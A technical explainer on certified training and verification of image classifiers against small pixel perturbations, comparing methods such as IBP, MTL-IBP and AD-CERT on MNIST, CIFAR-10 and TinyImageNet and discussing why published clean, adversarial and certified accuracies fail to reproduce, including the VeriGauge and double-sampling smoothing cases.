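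Whether CROWN-IBP improves on IBP depends on the radius. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP has a higher certified accuracy than IBP at 2/255 but a lower one at 8/255 (32.59% compared with 35.28%). When Kaulen and colleagues tuned β, which sets the share of the linear bound in training, they similarly found that ending with a large share worked best at 2/255, while ending with almost none was essential at 8/255.

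Training a network with one kind of bound can also make it hard to verify with another. Zhang and colleagues verified an IBP-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and got an error of 10.68% with intervals, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with an older linear relaxation. CROWN is usually tighter, but its linear lower bound for a ReLU can fall below zero, whereas the interval lower bound cannot because a ReLU's output is never negative.

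### Combining attacks with intervals

The interval loss overestimates the worst-case loss and an attack underestimates it, so SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP combine the two to get a closer estimate.

SABR first runs an attack to find a bad point, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around it. The box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and SABR moves it inwards if it would stick out of the allowed region. In the two-neuron example with λ = 1/2, an attack might find the point where both inputs are 0.4. The small box then covers 0.4 to 0.5 for each input, and the interval bound on the lead rises from −0.11 to 0.09, which is the true minimum. But on a real network, the small box may miss a worse point elsewhere in the region.

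TAPS divides the network into two parts. It computes intervals through the first part, which gives a box of possible neuron values, then runs PGD inside that box to attack the second part. The box includes combinations of values that no allowed image produces, so it can lead to an overestimate of the worst-case loss. PGD may miss the worst combination in the box and underestimate the loss, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS, a variant, starts from SABR's small input box.

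MTL-IBP simply averages the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is IBP. Good values of α can be very small because the interval loss can be very large. If the interval bound on one lead is −100, the interval loss is about 100. With α = 0.01, the weighted interval loss adds about 1 to the total, which is ten times an adversarial loss of 0.1.

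None of these three losses is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid, because a sound verifier checks the trained network and doesn't use the training loss.

AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues' method, changes the adversarial part. They first train a "teacher" network on attacked images, then train a second network, the student, with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}.$$

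KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The loss is low when the student gives the attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead over its rivals grows. Here the adversarial part of the loss has a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class 90% and a rival 5%, that part is lowest when the student's lead over that rival is log(90/5), or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. Their results are consistent with this but don't test it separately.

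### How much clean accuracy each method gives up

Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer architecture with each method, which makes it possible to separate the cost of resisting attacks from the cost of being provable. These are their clean accuracies:

| Dataset and radius | Ordinary training | PGD training | IBP | MTL-IBP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 98.54% | 98.74% |
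| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 67.49% | 78.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 48.51% | 54.28% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 26.77% | 35.97% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, and IBP lowers it by another 30.2. The second drop comes from making the network easy to bound. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 5.8 points higher than IBP's at 8/255 and 11.3 points higher at 2/255, where it can use much looser intervals.

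Part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from neurons that training switches off. Mao and colleagues found that on MNIST at ε = 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP keep more neurons active than IBP does, and they connect this with IBP's lower clean accuracy. But at ε = 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switch off more neurons than IBP and still have higher clean and certified accuracy, so the number of active neurons can't be the whole explanation.

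### Settings that trade clean for certified accuracy

Every method has at least one setting that controls the balance between clean and certified accuracy. A larger κ in IBP or CROWN-IBP gives the clean loss more weight. A smaller λ in SABR or a smaller α in MTL-IBP and AD-CERT weakens the pressure for tight intervals, which generally raises clean accuracy. A larger training radius shifts the balance toward certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found that it raised IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet.

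They also tuned all of each method's settings together. These are two of the resulting networks for each method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | More certified: clean / certified | More clean: clean / certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 50.98% / 35.35% | 52.59% / 35.09% |
| CROWN-IBP | 52.47% / 34.41% | 55.11% / 33.77% |
| SABR | 54.93% / 34.96% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.18% / 35.27% | 55.29% / 34.49% |

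With MTL-IBP, a gain of 1.11 points in clean accuracy comes with a loss of 0.78 points in certified accuracy, while with IBP a gain of 1.61 points comes with a loss of only 0.26. These trade-offs apply only between the two networks in each row, which can differ in several settings at once, but they show why a method's certified accuracy is hard to interpret without its clean accuracy.

Raising clean accuracy doesn't always lower certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT on TinyImageNet with eight values of α from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As α fell, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. Loosening the restriction on an overly restricted network can improve both measures, because more correct answers leave more images to certify. The trade-off begins only below some value of α, where the bounds become so loose that the verifier fails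 on images the network classifies correctly.

The best setting depends strongly on the radius. Mao and colleagues compared the width of the interval bounds with the best possible width, using a linear approximation of each network. At small radii, the networks with the loosest intervals had the highest certified accuracy, because a complete verifier could make up for the looseness. At large radii, this pattern was not clear, and all the networks had much tighter intervals.

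### Verified error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 since 2018

The best earlier result that Gowal and colleagues cite at this radius is a verified error of 19.32%. It probably comes from Xiao and colleagues' training for stable ReLUs, which Gowal and colleagues describe as the state of the art once a mixed-integer solver has checked the network. IBP reduced the error to 8.05%. Later figures come from several different verifiers:

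| Year | Training method | Verified error | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before IBP | Probably ReLU stability | 19.32% | Probably mixed-integer |
| 2018 | IBP, Gowal and colleagues | 8.05% | Mixed-integer, 10 minutes per image, then a linear program |
| 2018 | The same IBP network | 8.21% | Intervals only |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues | 7.02% | Intervals only |
| 2025 | IBP, Mao and colleagues | 6.20% | MN-BaB (branch and bound), 1,000 seconds per image |
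| 2025 | TAPS, Mao and colleagues | 6.05% | The same |
| 2026 | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | 6.02% | αβ-CROWN (branch and bound) |
| 2026 | IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 6.00% | αβ-CROWN, 300 seconds per image |

The 2018 and 2019 headline figures aren't directly comparable, because only the 2018 figure was computed with an exact solver. When both are computed with interval bounds, the error falls from 8.21% to 7.02%. Zhang and colleagues give 8.55% as the IBP baseline, which would make the improvement slightly larger.

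IBP reduced the number of uncertified images by 1,127, from 1,932, in one step. The number has fallen by only about 102 more since CROWN-IBP. Better training may account for less than that, since a complete verifier would probably have certified a few more images for the 2019 network, as it did for 16 images in 2018. Better tuning explains much of the rest. The lowest figure in the table is for IBP, the oldest of the interval methods, although Kaulen and colleagues chose its settings using the test images, which may make its result look slightly better than it should.

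The networks' remaining errors are largely on the same images. Of the 10,000 test images, all six of Mao and colleagues' certified methods succeeded on 9,180 and none succeeded on 452. If the failures were independent, all six would fail together on almost no images. Even choosing the best of the six networks for each image would leave an error of 4.52%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that interval-based methods have probably reached a performance barrier on this benchmark.

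### Why MNIST allows such a large radius

A radius of 0.3 covers almost a third of the range from black to white. Networks can tolerate it on MNIST because most pixels are close to one end of that range. The background is black, the strokes are mostly white, and grey appears mainly along the edges. Pixel values average about 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.308. If every pixel were exactly black or white and the average stayed the same, the standard deviation would be only slightly higher, at 0.337.

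Two ReLUs in a row can remove the perturbation from a black or white pixel completely:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.7 - x), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.4 - h).$$

A black pixel can rise to at most 0.3, so $h$ is at least 0.4 and $g$ is 0. A white pixel can fall to at least 0.7, so $h$ is 0 and $g$ is 0.4. In both cases $g$ is the same for every allowed change, and interval bounds show this exactly. A grey pixel at 0.5 can move anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so $g$ can take any value from 0 to 0.4. Only grey pixels therefore leave any uncertainty for the later layers. A trained network needn't use these weights, but the example shows that a large perturbation can be easy to remove when there is a wide gap between the dark and light pixel values.

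Photographs have no such gap, because their colour values spread over the whole range. Wherever a network places a threshold, many pixels lie close enough for a small change to push them across it. Photographs also carry much of their information in small differences in brightness, which a perturbation can create or erase.

### CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet

Researchers use much smaller radii for photographs. The usual larger radius on CIFAR-10, 8/255, is about a tenth of 0.3, and the TinyImageNet radius of 1/255 is less than a seventieth. Certified accuracy is still far lower. Melis and colleagues' networks allow a comparison with one training method:

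| Dataset and radius | Clean | Adversarial | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is the highest in their comparison for a ReLU network. SortNet, which uses a different kind of neuron designed to limit how quickly its output can change, reaches 40.39%. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% certified accuracy with a retuned MTL-IBP network whose clean accuracy is 39.75%.

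A better verifier could raise the student's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.85 percentage points, because attacks already succeed on all but 36.69% of the images. Larger gains would require a better network. The adversarially trained teacher has a clean accuracy of 73.55% and an adversarial accuracy of 41.99%, both higher than the student's, but the verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Making the network certifiable therefore lowered clean accuracy by almost 20 points. On MNIST, the same step lowered clean accuracy by 0.58 points, and the student's adversarial accuracy was 0.81 points higher than the teacher's.

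The percentages for different datasets also have different baselines. A network that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 but 0.5% on TinyImageNet, which has 20 times as many classes. TinyImageNet's 30.67% is therefore about 30 points above its baseline, while CIFAR-10's 35.84% is about 26 points above, although the TinyImageNet radius is one eighth as large. Certified training can severely reduce clean accuracy, as Gowal and colleagues found in 2018 when they tried IBP on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64×64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, IBP training raised the clean error from 48.84% to 84.04%, and interval bounds certified 6.13% of the images.

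## Re-evaluating a trained network: which numbers should match

A trained network's saved weights are fixed, so re-evaluating it should give almost exactly the published clean accuracy. Adversarial accuracy can legitimately change with the attack, and certified accuracy with the verifier. All three can change if the new program prepares the images differently or tests different ones. A different choice of test images probably explains the discrepancies in one published attempt to check certified robustness results.

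### Clean accuracy

Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass through the network per image and involves no random choices, so with the same code only rounding can change the result. On 10,000 test images, a difference of one or two images would be unremarkable. A difference of half a percentage point is 50 images, far more than rounding would cause in an ordinary network.

Larger differences usually come from the code around the network. If the original program standardised the pixel values and the new one doesn't, the network receives inputs on a different scale from its training data. The new program may also store the pixels or colour channels in a different order. Users of Secure Learning Lab's *VeriGauge*, a toolkit that runs about 20 verification methods, have to specify that colour channels come first and use the toolkit's own version of any layer that flattens the image into a list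 of numbers. They also have to include standardisation as the network's first layer, so that the radius applies to the original pixels.

Batch normalisation can cause a less obvious error. During evaluation, the network should rescale its values using averages saved during training. If the evaluator leaves the network in training mode, it uses averages over the current batch instead, so its prediction for one digit can depend on which other digits are in the batch.

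The order of the classes matters too. If the new program swaps the labels of two MNIST digits, it counts nearly every image of both digits as wrong, which lowers clean accuracy by about 20 points. Adversarial and certified accuracy also fall, since they include only correct answers.

Finally, the evaluator may have tested only some of the images. If a network classifies a share $p$ of the full test set correctly, its accuracy on a random sample of $n$ images typically differs from $p$ by about

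$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a network with 95% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2.2 percentage points with 100 test images and 0.7 with 1,000. The formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of images, and it also applies to adversarial and certified accuracy.

### The VeriGauge case study

In *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) describe trying to validate the survey by Li and colleagues with VeriGauge, which Li's team had released for this purpose.

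The survey includes a benchmark of verifiers. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained seven architectures, with between 50 and about 200,000 neurons, once with PGD (labelled "adv") and once with CROWN-IBP ("cadv"). They ran 17 deterministic verifiers on all 14 networks, using the same 100 randomly drawn test images throughout, and counted how many images each verifier could certify at ε = 8/255. Each verifier had 60 seconds per image, and a timeout counted as a failure. They also measured clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. The MNIST results, which Moulton and colleagues tried to reproduce, appear only on the benchmark's website.

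Moulton and colleagues began with a recent graphics card, an RTX 4090, and Ubuntu Linux running inside Windows 11. They met these obstacles:

| Obstacle | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Four non-Python packages in the installation script were outdated or incompatible | Found and installed them by hand |
| Some of the listed Python package versions were no longer available, and a package called cdd contained Python 2 code | Corrected the code of cdd by hand |
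| The toolkit needs a part of TensorFlow that version 2 lacks, and TensorFlow 1 doesn't support Python 3.8 or later | Installed Python 3.7 alongside the system's own version |
| VeriGauge couldn't use the graphics card, because the driver and CUDA (Nvidia's software for running calculations on its cards) were too new | Installed an older version of CUDA, then moved to an older computer with a GTX 1080 |
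| A command that ran seven verification methods used up 8 GB of memory, then 16 GB | Set aside 64 GB of disk space as extra memory |
| The same command then requested 18.5 GB on a graphics card with 8 GB | Ran a smaller set of tests |

Most of these problems come from how the toolkit was put together. VeriGauge includes code from five other research projects, so one installation has to satisfy all of them, with both PyTorch 1.4 and TensorFlow 1.15, which are older than the RTX 4090. Others came from the evaluators' setup. Secure Learning Lab had tested the toolkit on Linux and macOS and didn't guarantee that it would run on Windows. Moulton and colleagues kept the newer driver on their first computer because Windows needed it. One repair may also have been unnecessary, since the cdd package they cite is a tool for moving between folders. They had separately installed pycddlib, a geometry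 library that programs also import as cdd.

Sixteen of the original tests "more or less successfully ran". Moulton and colleagues report one in detail. It used k-ReLU, a verifier that bounds several ReLUs together, on an MNIST network with seven fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons, and it produced five log files, one for each set of weights. The table shows every figure they compare. The second column is based on the assumption that 1 and 3 in the labels stand for training radii of 0.1 and 0.3, and the last column comes from applying the sampling formula above to 100 images.

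| Weights | Probable training | Published | Rerun | Difference, points | Typical sampling error, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Ordinary | 95.05% | 95.00% | −0.05 | 2.2 |
| Adv1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 98.00% | 98.00% | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Cadv1 | CROWN-IBP, ε = 0.1 | 96.89% | 96.00% | −0.89 | 1.7 |
| Adv3 | PGD, ε = 0.3 | 83.27% | 78.00% | −5.27 | 3.7 |
| Cadv3 | CROWN-IBP, ε = 0.3 | 35.87% | 28.00% | −7.87 | 4.8 |

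All five published figures are clean accuracies, from the section of the website with that title. "Adv3" names a set of weights, not an attack on the network. Because clean accuracy is measured on unmodified images, the gaps for Adv3 and Cadv3 can't show weaknesses under stronger attacks, although Moulton and colleagues suggest they do.

Moulton and colleagues almost certainly reused the saved weights, though they never say so outright. Their paper describes no training, and the command they give only evaluates networks. VeriGauge's instructions are to download the weights, with training as an option.

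### Why the VeriGauge figures differ

The 7.87-point fall in clean accuracy is more likely due to the number of test images than to a serious error, although a fall this large with the same weights would normally point to an error. All five rerun figures are whole percentages, and the smallest sample that can give both 95% and 98% is 100 images, which is also the size of the survey's fixed sample. The published figures must come from a larger set, probably all 10,000 test images, because 100 images can't give 95.05%.

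If the rerun used 100 images, the Cadv3 network classified 28 correctly when about 36 were expected, and the Adv3 network classified 78 correctly when about 83 were expected. A random sample would give a result this low or lower about 6% of the time for Cadv3 and about 10% of the time for Adv3. Neither result is unusual among five comparisons. All five networks would also have been tested on the same images, so a slightly difficult sample would lower several results at once.

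The sampling explanation also accounts for which gaps are large. Sampling error is greatest when accuracy is near 50%, and the two networks with the lowest accuracies have the largest gaps. Moulton and colleagues emphasise the relative difference of 21.94% for Cadv3, which makes the gap look larger because they divide it by a low accuracy. (A clean accuracy of 35.87% is very poor for MNIST, and suggests that certified training largely failed for this network.)

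An evaluator could test this explanation by loading the five sets of weights and classifying all 10,000 images. This should take seconds and doesn't require the verifiers that were hard to install. If the results still differed from the published ones, the evaluator could rule out sampling and check preprocessing next.

### Whether the case supports talk of a crisis

Moulton and colleagues conclude that some differences are "quite profound" and show a "reproducibility deficiency" in the original study. They called the discrepancies slight in the abstract of an earlier version, *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (2024), and that description fits the figures better.

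They do show that VeriGauge was very hard to run by 2024. If nobody can run the software, nobody can check the survey's results, and mistakes could go unnoticed. They recommend distributing such software in containers, which package a program with its libraries. This would have avoided many of the version conflicts, but it wouldn't have provided more memory, and a container still depends on the host computer's graphics driver.

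Failing to run a test doesn't show that its published result is wrong. The comparison covers one architecture and includes no adversarial or certified accuracies, although certified accuracy is the survey's main subject. Moulton and colleagues ran k-ReLU in modes that calculate certified accuracy and the average certified radius, but they don't compare either with the published results. They cite other research for the claim that science has a reproducibility crisis. Their own case adds evidence about old software, but it can't show how often certified robustness results fail to reproduce, which would require counting both successes and failures over many attempts.

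### Adversarial accuracy

Repeating an attack can give a different adversarial accuracy even on the same weights and images, because PGD starts from random points. Suppose it finds an adversarial example for one image from 5% of possible starting points. The chance that at least one of $k$ starts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^k,$$

which is 5% for one start, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. An evaluator who uses fewer starts will therefore tend to report a higher adversarial accuracy.

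Changing only the random seed usually changes the total very little. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 images each have an even chance of surviving the attack. Two runs will disagree on about 25 images, but most of these changes will cancel, so the totals will typically differ by about five images, or 0.05 points. An evaluator who saves the successful perturbations can combine the runs and count an image as a failure if any run broke it. The combined figure is never higher than that of any single run, so it is a better upper bound on true robust accuracy.

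An attack's strength depends on its step size as well as its number of steps. Li and colleagues used 100 steps of ε/50, which add up to 2ε, just enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. Ten steps of the same size could move it only 0.2ε from its starting point, so the attack would be much weaker and the network would look more robust. VeriGauge takes its attacks from the CleverHans library, and a different version or library may use other default settings. The evaluator should therefore copy the settings explicitly instead of relying on the attack's name.

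A stronger attack can lower the measured adversarial accuracy even if the original evaluators made no mistake. If a weaker attack gives a higher figure, the published figure is still the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy, because the adversarial examples found by the original attack still exist.

### Time limits and hardware

Interval bounds and CROWN with fixed slopes should give the same certificates each time, except for images whose bounds are so close to zero that rounding matters. These verifiers make no random choices and usually finish well within the time limit. Results from complete verifiers are more likely to change between runs, because every timeout counts as a failure.

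The survey's benchmark shows how large this effect can be for four of the CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, where each percentage point represents one image. Li and colleagues classify both the mixed-integer verifier and AI², which uses branch and bound, as complete.

| Network and training | Mixed-integer | AI² | Intervals | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected B, PGD | 1% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
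| Fully connected C, CROWN-IBP | 0% | 22% | 30% | 34% |
| Convolutional B, CROWN-IBP | 36% | 20% | 35% | 39% |
| Convolutional D, CROWN-IBP | 0% | 0% | 28% | 31% |

The two complete verifiers would have to agree on every image if they had unlimited time, but with 60 seconds their results for convolutional network B differ by 16 points. For fully connected network C, the mixed-integer verifier certified none of the 100 images, although intervals proved that at least 30 are robust. If someone reran the mixed-integer verifier for a day per image and certified 32%, that result and the original 0% could both be correct.

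A time limit in seconds also allows different amounts of computation on different computers. On a machine twice as fast, a 60-second limit works like a 120-second limit on the original. Running several jobs at once or running short of memory reduces the computation done within the limit. Moulton and colleagues supplemented their computer's memory with disk space, which is much slower, so a time-limited verifier could have certified fewer images on their computer even with identical software and weights.

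The effect is often smaller than these examples suggest. If each additional ReLU the verifier has to split doubles the running time, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more split within the same time limit, and one ten times as fast about three more. Few images may fall within that narrow range of difficulty, especially if the verifier has already settled most of the test set.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, two complete verifiers disagreed on 15 of 10,000 images, so their certified accuracies can differ by at most 0.15 percentage points. A disagreement is harmless if one verifier ran out of time.

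The second thing to check is the time limit. Kaulen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 trade-off curves stayed the same when they cut the limit to 100 seconds, so the shorter limit was enough to compare the training methods. Someone who wants to reproduce a particular certified accuracy should still use the original limit.

The verifier and its time limit matter most for networks with loose interval bounds, such as Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network. For the MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP, the result would change by just 0.16 points if a rerun lost every certificate that the mixed-integer solver had added to those from interval bounds.

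A longer time limit should add certificates without removing any if the computer and all other settings stay the same. If certified accuracy falls after the limit is raised, something else probably changed, such as the verifier version, the radius or the set of images. Evaluators can make such a drop easier to investigate by publishing each image's result and running time, with timeouts listed separately from adversarial examples.

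### Random samples in smoothing

With randomised smoothing, a new seed changes the certified radii slightly. If the base network gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies of an input, the radius from 100,000 samples typically varies by about 0.01σ between runs, which is 0.005 at σ = 0.5. With 1,000 samples, the variation is about ten times as large.

The choice of test images can have a larger effect. Li and colleagues drew 500 test images at random for their main smoothing results. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points, and two evaluators who each drew their own 500 images would typically differ by about 3.2 points. Publishing the list of images avoids this difference by letting others test on the same ones.

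### The double sampling reproduction

*[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) tests published certified accuracies more broadly. Double sampling extends ordinary smoothing by measuring how often the base network gives its main answer under two noise distributions with different spreads. The ordinary certificate must hold for every network consistent with the first measurement. The second measurement rules out some of these networks, so the method can often prove a larger radius.

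The researchers used the original code and received help from its authors, including Linyi Li and Bo Li from the VeriGauge survey. They trained the networks themselves, so their results also include variation from new training runs. They reran the main certification experiments for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 with three training methods (Gaussian noise, Consistency and SmoothMix), which gave 63 certified accuracies for each dataset. They ran these experiments three times and calculated 95% confidence intervals.

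No MNIST result differed from the original by more than 1.5 percentage points. The researchers state that their CIFAR-10 results came within 1.7%, but three of the 63 differ by more than 1.7 points, and the largest difference is 4.2. These results include the largest gaps:

| Dataset, σ and training | ℓ2 radius | Original | Rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.50, Gaussian noise | 1.50 | 59.1% | 59.8 ± 1.8% |
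| MNIST, 0.50, SmoothMix | 1.00 | 93.4% | 91.9 ± 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50, Gaussian noise | 0.50 | 42.7% | 40.6 ± 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25, SmoothMix | 0.25 | 64.7% | 60.5 ± 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25, SmoothMix | 0.50 | 55.5% | 53.2 ± 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25, SmoothMix | 0.75 | 41.1% | 42.5 ± 0.5% |

The 4.2-point gap is seven times the half-width of the confidence interval, so the variation between the three runs doesn't explain it. Accuracy fell at the two smaller radii and rose at the largest, whereas a problem with certification, such as too few noise samples, would probably have lowered it at every radius. A difference in SmoothMix training would fit this pattern better, though the published results don't show what the difference was.

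The researchers also compared the two certificates on their own CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 0.50. The results for training with Gaussian noise support the original claim, as double sampling raised certified accuracy at radius 1.00 from 16.4% to 20.2% and the average certified radius from 0.435 to 0.467. With SmoothMix, the average radius was 0.638 for both certificates, and double sampling gave slightly lower certified accuracy at radius 0.25 (52.7% compared with 53.4%). Double sampling can lose accuracy when a fixed number of samples is split between the two distributions, because each estimate is then less precise. In their own extension of the method, Li and colleagues divided 100,000 samples equally between the two distributions.

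All of these experiments used generalised Gaussian noise, which suits double sampling. The advantage disappeared with standard Gaussian noise, where the network trained with Gaussian noise had an average radius of 0.503 under the ordinary certificate and 0.496 under double sampling. Both are higher than the 0.467 that double sampling gave with generalised Gaussian noise. The reproduction therefore supports the claim that double sampling can improve a certificate for a given network and noise distribution, but not the claim that it gives the largest average radius overall.

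The researchers lacked the computing power to reproduce the original ImageNet results. They had a single V100 graphics card, and certification took more than 10 hours for each MNIST experiment and more than 25 for each CIFAR-10 experiment, with some taking over 65. Three runs of nine CIFAR-10 settings would take at least 675 hours, or four weeks.

### Symptoms and likely causes

Clean accuracy is worth checking first, because an error there carries over to the other two figures. This table assumes both evaluators used the same weights.

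| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy differs by one or two images in 10,000 | Rounding | Whether the top two scores on those images are almost equal |
| Clean accuracy differs by several points, and the new figure is a whole percentage | A sample of 100 images | Accuracy on the full test set |
| Clean accuracy differs on the full test set | Wrong pixel scale, wrong weights file, or batch normalisation in training mode | The network's scores for one image in both programs |
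| Clean accuracy is about 20 points lower on a ten-class dataset | Two classes swapped | Accuracy for each class |
| Clean accuracy matches, but adversarial and certified accuracy are both much higher or lower | Different radius, or radius applied on a different pixel scale | The largest change allowed to an original pixel |
| Only adversarial accuracy is higher | Fewer starts, or steps too few or too small | Number of starts, and number of steps multiplied by step size |
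| Only adversarial accuracy is lower | Stronger attack | Whether the saved adversarial examples stay within the radius |
| Only certified accuracy is lower | Looser verifier, shorter limit, slower computer or too little memory | The number of timeouts and the verifier's settings |
| A smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is zero at large radii | Too few noise samples | The largest radius possible with that number of samples |
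| One evaluator certifies an image that the other attacks successfully | Different radius or preprocessing, or a false certificate | The adversarial example, run through both programs |

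## Retraining from a published recipe: why the accuracies move

Retraining a network from a published recipe produces new weights, so all three accuracies can change, including clean accuracy. The new network also needs its own proofs. Its results can test whether the recipe reliably produces networks as good as the published one, but they can't refute a certificate for the old network. Retrained networks have come within 0.1 percentage points of the published certified accuracy in one case and missed it by more than two points in another, but the recipes were rarely identical.

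### How one recipe leads to different weights

Training starts from random weights. For certified training, researchers usually draw them from a narrow Gaussian distribution, so that the first interval bounds don't become too wide. The program then shuffles the training images, divides them into batches and updates the weights once per batch. Methods that use attacks also start PGD from random points, and training on photographs usually includes random flips and crops.

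A seed fixes all these choices only if the program draws its random numbers in the same order. One extra draw, such as an additional starting point for an attack, changes every later draw. Two codebases that both use seed 0 can therefore produce unrelated networks.

Even the same program with the same seed can produce different weights. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding, so two runs can differ in the seventh digit after the first update. Training on MNIST for 70 epochs (passes through the training images) with 256 images per batch takes about 16,400 updates. If the difference grew by 0.1% per update, it would become about 13 million times larger, enough to change a weight completely. Kaulen and colleagues warn that this effect can noticeably change a network's performance.

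A new library version can also change the accuracy by changing the order of operations or a default setting. Kaulen and colleagues therefore list the exact versions of PyTorch, their training library CTRAIN and the library that computes their bounds. This helps others run the same code, but it doesn't remove the variation from the graphics processor.

Batch size is easy to overlook. Kaulen and colleagues used 512 images per batch to make full use of modern graphics cards, while earlier researchers usually used 256 on MNIST and 128 on CIFAR-10. For the same number of epochs, the larger batches halve the number of updates on MNIST and cut it to a quarter on CIFAR-10. Their preliminary tests suggested that larger batches make certified training less effective.

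The schedule for raising ε also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized MNIST networks while raising ε over 10, 15, 30 or 60 epochs. When the schedule was short, training on the interval loss alone (IBP) didn't converge reliably on all of them. Older recipes raise ε at a constant rate, while newer ones raise it exponentially for the first quarter of the schedule and at a constant rate after that. Many recipes also penalize wide intervals, and this penalty fades as ε approaches its target, so a longer schedule keeps it active longer.

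Finally, the researcher has to choose which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to evaluate. This might be the last one, the one that scores best on a quick test, or an average of several. Methods such as MTL-IBP have no good measure for choosing between checkpoints, so Mao and colleagues average the weights from several points in training. Interval bounds would be the quickest measure, but they can certify hardly any images for these networks.

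Mao and colleagues' codebase, CTBENCH, and CTRAIN illustrate how much room this leaves on MNIST at ε = 0.3. In both cases the researchers trained a seven-layer network, CNN7, for 70 epochs, but they made different choices elsewhere:

| Choice | CTBENCH | CTRAIN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel values | Unchanged | Standardised |
| Images per batch | 256 | 512 |
| Epochs spent raising ε | 20 | Tuned, from 10 to 52 |
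| Optimiser | Adam | Tuned: Adam, AdamW or RAdam |
| Initial learning rate | 0.0005 | Tuned, from 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| Starting points per training attack | 3 | 1 |

### Details missing from a recipe

A retrained network can miss the published figure because the paper left something out. Gowal and colleagues' 2018 paper on IBP reported a verified error of 68.44% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which is a certified accuracy of 31.56%. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the network, they got 27.32%. Gowal's team told them that the published result required an extra loss on images altered by PGD. Without that loss, the original certified accuracy was 26.48%, slightly below that of the retrained network. Zhang and colleagues also note that the original team trained its CIFAR-10 networks at 1.1 times the test radius, which the paper didn't explicitly mention.

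Gowal co-authored both papers, so this information was unusually easy to get. Someone working only from the 2018 paper might have concluded that the result was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' MNIST results are closer to a true replication. They used the same architecture and the same final κ of 1/2, which gives the clean loss and the interval loss equal weight. The table shows their error rates as accuracies, and all certified figures come from interval bounds.

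| Radius ε | Clean, published | Clean, retrained | Certified, published | Certified, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 98.94% | 98.92% | 97.08% | 97.25% |
| 0.2 | 98.34% | 97.88% | 95.47% | 95.25% |
| 0.3 | 98.34% | 97.88% | 91.79% | 91.53% |
| 0.4 | 98.34% | 97.88% | 84.99% | 84.63% |

The largest difference in certified accuracy is 0.36 points, or 36 images. Clean accuracy is the same at the three larger radii, apparently because a single network trained at ε = 0.4 supplied all three results, in both the original and the retrained results. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem to have retrained only two networks, not four, and one of them was slightly worse than the original on every measure.

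### Why clean and certified accuracy can move in opposite directions

Every certified image is also a correctly classified one, so

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \text{certified accuracy} + \text{share correct but not certified}.$$

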